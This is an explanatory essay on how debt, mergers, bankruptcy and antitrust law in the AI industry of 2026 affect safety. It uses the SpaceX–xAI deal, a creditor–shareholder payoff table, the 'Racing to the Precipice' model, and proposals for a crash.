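In 1893, Congress passed a law requiring railroads to fit air brakes and automatic couplers by 1898, because workers were losing their hands and lives coupling cars. After the Panic of 1893, the railroads said they could not afford the equipment, and the federal regulator gave them about two more years. Debt delayed the equipment, and the railroads eventually fitted it because the law required it, not because their bankers did.

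### Whether creditors drove a merger in 2026

No public evidence shows that creditors forced or proposed any merger of AI developers in 2026. The largest deal, SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February, came from Elon Musk, who controlled both companies. Reuters' *Elon Musk fuses SpaceX and xAI in $1tn mega deal* reported that the deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, making it the largest takeover on record. Musk's stated reasons included building data centres in space.

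xAI's need for cash probably contributed to the merger too. In *Elon Musk's SpaceX acquires xAI, merging his two most ambitious companies*, Isidore (2026) wrote that the merger could be a sign of how much cash xAI needed. But the deal's structure gave xAI's creditors little power over the merger. SpaceX kept xAI as a separate subsidiary and did not take on its debts, which included at least $12 billion inherited from the social network X. According to Teslarati's *SpaceX's xAI merger keeps legal liability and debt at arm's length*, the structure also avoided a clause that could have let bondholders demand immediate repayment after a change of control. Debt therefore influenced the form of the merger, but there is no public sign that lenders asked for the merger itself. The deal also did not reduce the number of independent frontier developers, since SpaceX was not one before.

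In August SpaceX also completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Cursor said the deal would give it access to enough computing to build stronger models (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). A shortage of computing can lead a company to sell itself to a richer owner even when no lender is pressing it.

Lenders have also prepared for a merger that may never happen. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Tesla's loan agreements of 29 September allow it to combine with another company that Musk controls if two agencies give investment-grade ratings for 90 days. The lenders set a financial condition for a merger but did not demand that Tesla merge. Private talks could have gone further in any of these cases.

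### Why creditors and shareholders disagree about risk

The owners of a company close to default have little left to lose. Suppose the company owes 100 and can choose between a safe plan that yields 100 and a gamble that yields either 160 or 20 with equal probability.

| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creditors | 100 | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
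| Total | 100 | 160 | 20 | 90 |

The gamble loses 10 on average, but shareholders gain 30 because creditors lose 40. Michael Jensen and William Meckling analysed this conflict in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A developer in debt might gamble by skipping a round of tests and releasing a model early, hoping that sales will save the company.

The two sides could settle. If creditors gave shareholders 35 to choose the safe plan, creditors would keep 65 instead of an expected 60, and shareholders would get 35 instead of 30. A merger could also solve the problem. A rich buyer that took on the whole debt would have to repay 100 in every case, so it would prefer a plan that yields 100 to one that yields 90. This works only if the buyer is liable for the debt. SpaceX is not liable for xAI's, so the merger did not automatically remove the incentive to choose the riskier plan.

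The table omits harm to outsiders, which neither creditors nor shareholders have counted. Suppose that when the gamble fails, it also does 200 of damage to outsiders, who recover nothing. Outsiders then lose 100 on average, ten times what creditors and shareholders lose together.

Creditors can even prefer the more dangerous plan, because they want to avoid losing money and some dangerous plans make money very reliably. If a careful release yields 90 and harms nobody, while a careless one reliably yields 100 and does 50 of damage to outsiders, creditors will choose the careless one unless the law makes the company pay for the damage.

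### Whether fewer developers would be safer

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, contains the best-known argument that having fewer AI developers would be safer. It models a race between teams to build a powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is *c* − *s*, because caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster and every team gets nothing.

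A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a rival's at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of "enmity" between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can just overtake by choosing *s* − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will not try to overtake as long as

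*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

So the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. More teams usually means a smaller gap between the best two, and so less safety. With μ = 4, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23% | 12% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 4 | 39% | 22% |
| 6 | 50% | 31% |

Mergers that left three teams instead of six would reduce the risk from 50% to 32%. Halving the enmity among all six teams would reduce it to 31% without any mergers. This lends some support to a joint body if it can make rivals mind less about losing, perhaps through an agreement to share the benefits of whichever AI comes first. The values of μ and *e* are illustrative, so the comparison is more useful than the percentages.

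In the model, having more teams is sometimes safer. When each team knows only its own capability, enmity is low (*e* = 0.1), and μ is again 4, adding a third team reduces the risk from about 2.5% to 0.7%. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more careful.

Which teams merge also matters. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 1 can be completely safe. If the second and third teams merged and narrowed the gap to 0.4, the leader would cut its safety to 0.4 and the chance of disaster would rise to 60%. Creditors who arrange a merger between two struggling developers could therefore make the race more dangerous.

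The model leaves out most of what independent developers do for one another, such as the cross-tests that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2025. A merged company could keep two testing teams, but one management would decide what they could publish. Customers, governments and employees would also have fewer alternatives if they disliked how the company behaved. If a single company had by far the most capable AI, its mistakes would affect more people, and governments might find the company harder to regulate.

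Safety staff may lose their jobs as well. A buyer usually expects to save money by cutting duplicate departments, and two safety teams can look like duplicates. In *After the AI Crash*, a paper from Vanderbilt University, Ramzanali (2026) expects large technology companies to lay off workers and pause research and development spending in a crash. Companies might spare safety research, but it brings in little revenue in the short term.

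Nuclear power offers some contrary evidence. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman studied American reactors that moved from regulated local utilities to companies that sold power in open markets and often owned many plants. She found no sign that safety got worse, and on some measures it may have improved. Experienced owners could presumably spread good practices across their plants. But federal inspectors and INPO kept checking those plants, and nobody has comparable authority over AI developers.

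### What happens to safety promises and model weights

A buyer's obligations depend on what it buys. If it acquires a whole company, as SpaceX did with xAI, the company's contracts normally continue, including membership of a joint body. The new owner can leave that body on whatever terms the contract allows. If it buys only the weights, the computers and the brand, it usually does not have to take on the membership. Voluntary pledges such as the White House accord do not legally bind a buyer in either case.

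Bankruptcy weakens contracts further. With the court's approval, an insolvent American company can reject a contract that both sides still have to perform. The joint body could claim damages, but its claim would rank with those of other unsecured creditors. If the member owed $10 million for leaving early and those creditors received 20 cents on the dollar, the joint body would get $2 million. A clause that cancels or changes the contract because a member has filed for bankruptcy is also usually unenforceable.

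A company's legal duties are more likely to survive bankruptcy than its promises. A bankrupt company must keep obeying state law while it operates, and regulators can usually enforce public-safety rules against it. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that a bankruptcy trustee could not abandon a site with leaking toxic oil in violation of state safety laws. A court might apply similar reasoning to a dangerous model that a bankrupt developer left on poorly guarded servers, but only if a law already required someone to guard it.

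California's SB 53 may not fill that gap, because a company that bought the weights and ran the model without training one of its own could argue that the law does not cover it.

Weights are also unusually easy to mishandle in a sale. Unlike a building, they can be copied, so a bankrupt estate could sell them to several buyers. That might raise more money for creditors, but each copy would need protection. Engineers who know how to secure the weights may resign once their shares are worthless. Export controls and national-security reviews would limit sales to foreign buyers but do little about careless American buyers.

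The bankruptcy of the genetic-testing company 23andMe, which filed in March 2025, is a useful precedent. The company's most valuable asset was the DNA data of millions of customers. American bankruptcy law provides for an independent privacy ombudsman when a company wants to sell personal data in breach of its own privacy policy, and the court appointed one. A non-profit led by the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, bought the business for $305 million and promised to honour the existing privacy policies. No equivalent rule requires a safety ombudsman when a bankrupt company sells a frontier model.

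While its members are still solvent, a consortium could ask each one to put money in a separate trust to pay for guarding its model weights during a bankruptcy. It could also ask each member to promise that any buyer will accept the same safety duties. The promise will probably hold up less well in bankruptcy than the trust, so a legislature that wanted reliable protection would have to write the buyer's duties into law.

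### When a rival may buy a failing developer

US merger law makes an exception for a company that would otherwise disappear. The Supreme Court accepted this defence in *International Shoe v. FTC* (1930) and narrowed it in *Citizen Publishing v. United States* (1969). The companies have to show that:

- the failing company probably cannot meet its debts
- it has little prospect of recovering through a bankruptcy reorganisation
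- nobody else whose purchase would do less harm to competition is available to buy it

In the earlier example, lenders expected $42 billion from a rival and $36 billion from a newcomer. The newcomer's offer was well above the $20 billion the assets would fetch in a quick sale. The authorities would therefore normally treat it as a reasonable alternative, and the defence would fail. Competition law would then cost the lenders $6 billion but keep one more independent developer.

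Few leading developers could use the failing-firm defence today. Anthropic has too much cash, and xAI belongs to a company that can still borrow. OpenAI loses money but can still sell shares. A developer in trouble might also be able to reorganise by cutting its research and selling access to its existing models, in which case it would not meet the second condition. The European Commission applies a similar test and also asks whether the assets would leave the market without the merger.

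A fast sale could weaken the review. The first waiting period for a bankruptcy sale in the United States is 15 days, half the usual 30, although the authorities can extend it by asking for more information. Lenders would argue that delay was destroying the business, since customers and researchers leave quickly. The authorities would have little time to consider safety, which the failing-firm test does not cover anyway.

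A buyer might avoid an ordinary merger. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a struggling AI developer, and paid about $650 million, mostly to license its models. Inflection remained a separate company but stopped competing at the frontier. Britain's competition authority decided that it could review the deal as a merger, then cleared it. A joint body's rules should therefore cover mass hiring and licences as well as takeovers.

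### Two proposals for a crash

A government could also rescue a developer. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of a federal backstop for AI infrastructure, then backed away from it after a public outcry. Two American policy groups have since published plans for responding to a crash, and both oppose bailouts.

Ramzanali's Vanderbilt paper is mostly about what Congress should build afterwards. Ramzanali proposes turning abandoned data centres into a public cloud, continuing to pay for AI research that companies might drop, and creating a new regulator. Another proposal is to separate AI models from data centres, as the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. If the government did give companies money, Ramzanali would want the public to get something in return, such as shares.

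The Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Matthew Scherer, mainly argues against a rescue. Scherer expects companies to argue that they are too important to fail, that their collapse would spread, and that they were sound businesses hit by bad luck. He rejects each argument and says that bailouts encourage the risk-taking that leads to the next crisis.

Ramzanali and Scherer disagree mainly over how far the damage would spread. Ramzanali thinks a crash could resemble 2008, because pension funds, insurers and other lenders hold so much AI debt. Scherer replies that technology companies are not like banks and that their failure would not spread in a similar way. He is right that AI companies do not hold people's savings, but the autumn's events give Ramzanali some support. According to Schmedders, the European Central Bank warned in November that AI debt was tying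 parts of the financial system together. If Ramzanali is right, a government might have to choose between an unpopular rescue and a hurried merger.

Both groups wrote before much of the industry's recent growth. Ramzanali put 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion, according to The Daily Upside. Higher revenue makes the collapse of a leading developer less likely, though the debts have grown too.

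The Vanderbilt plan has more practical uses for a joint safety body. A public cloud could provide the secure computing that members would otherwise have to buy. Separating models from data centres would presumably stop Google, Amazon or Microsoft from absorbing a failing developer. This would keep more developers independent but remove the buyers most able to pay. If Congress attached conditions to a rescue, it could require the company to join the body, accept its auditors and pass those duties on to any later owner.
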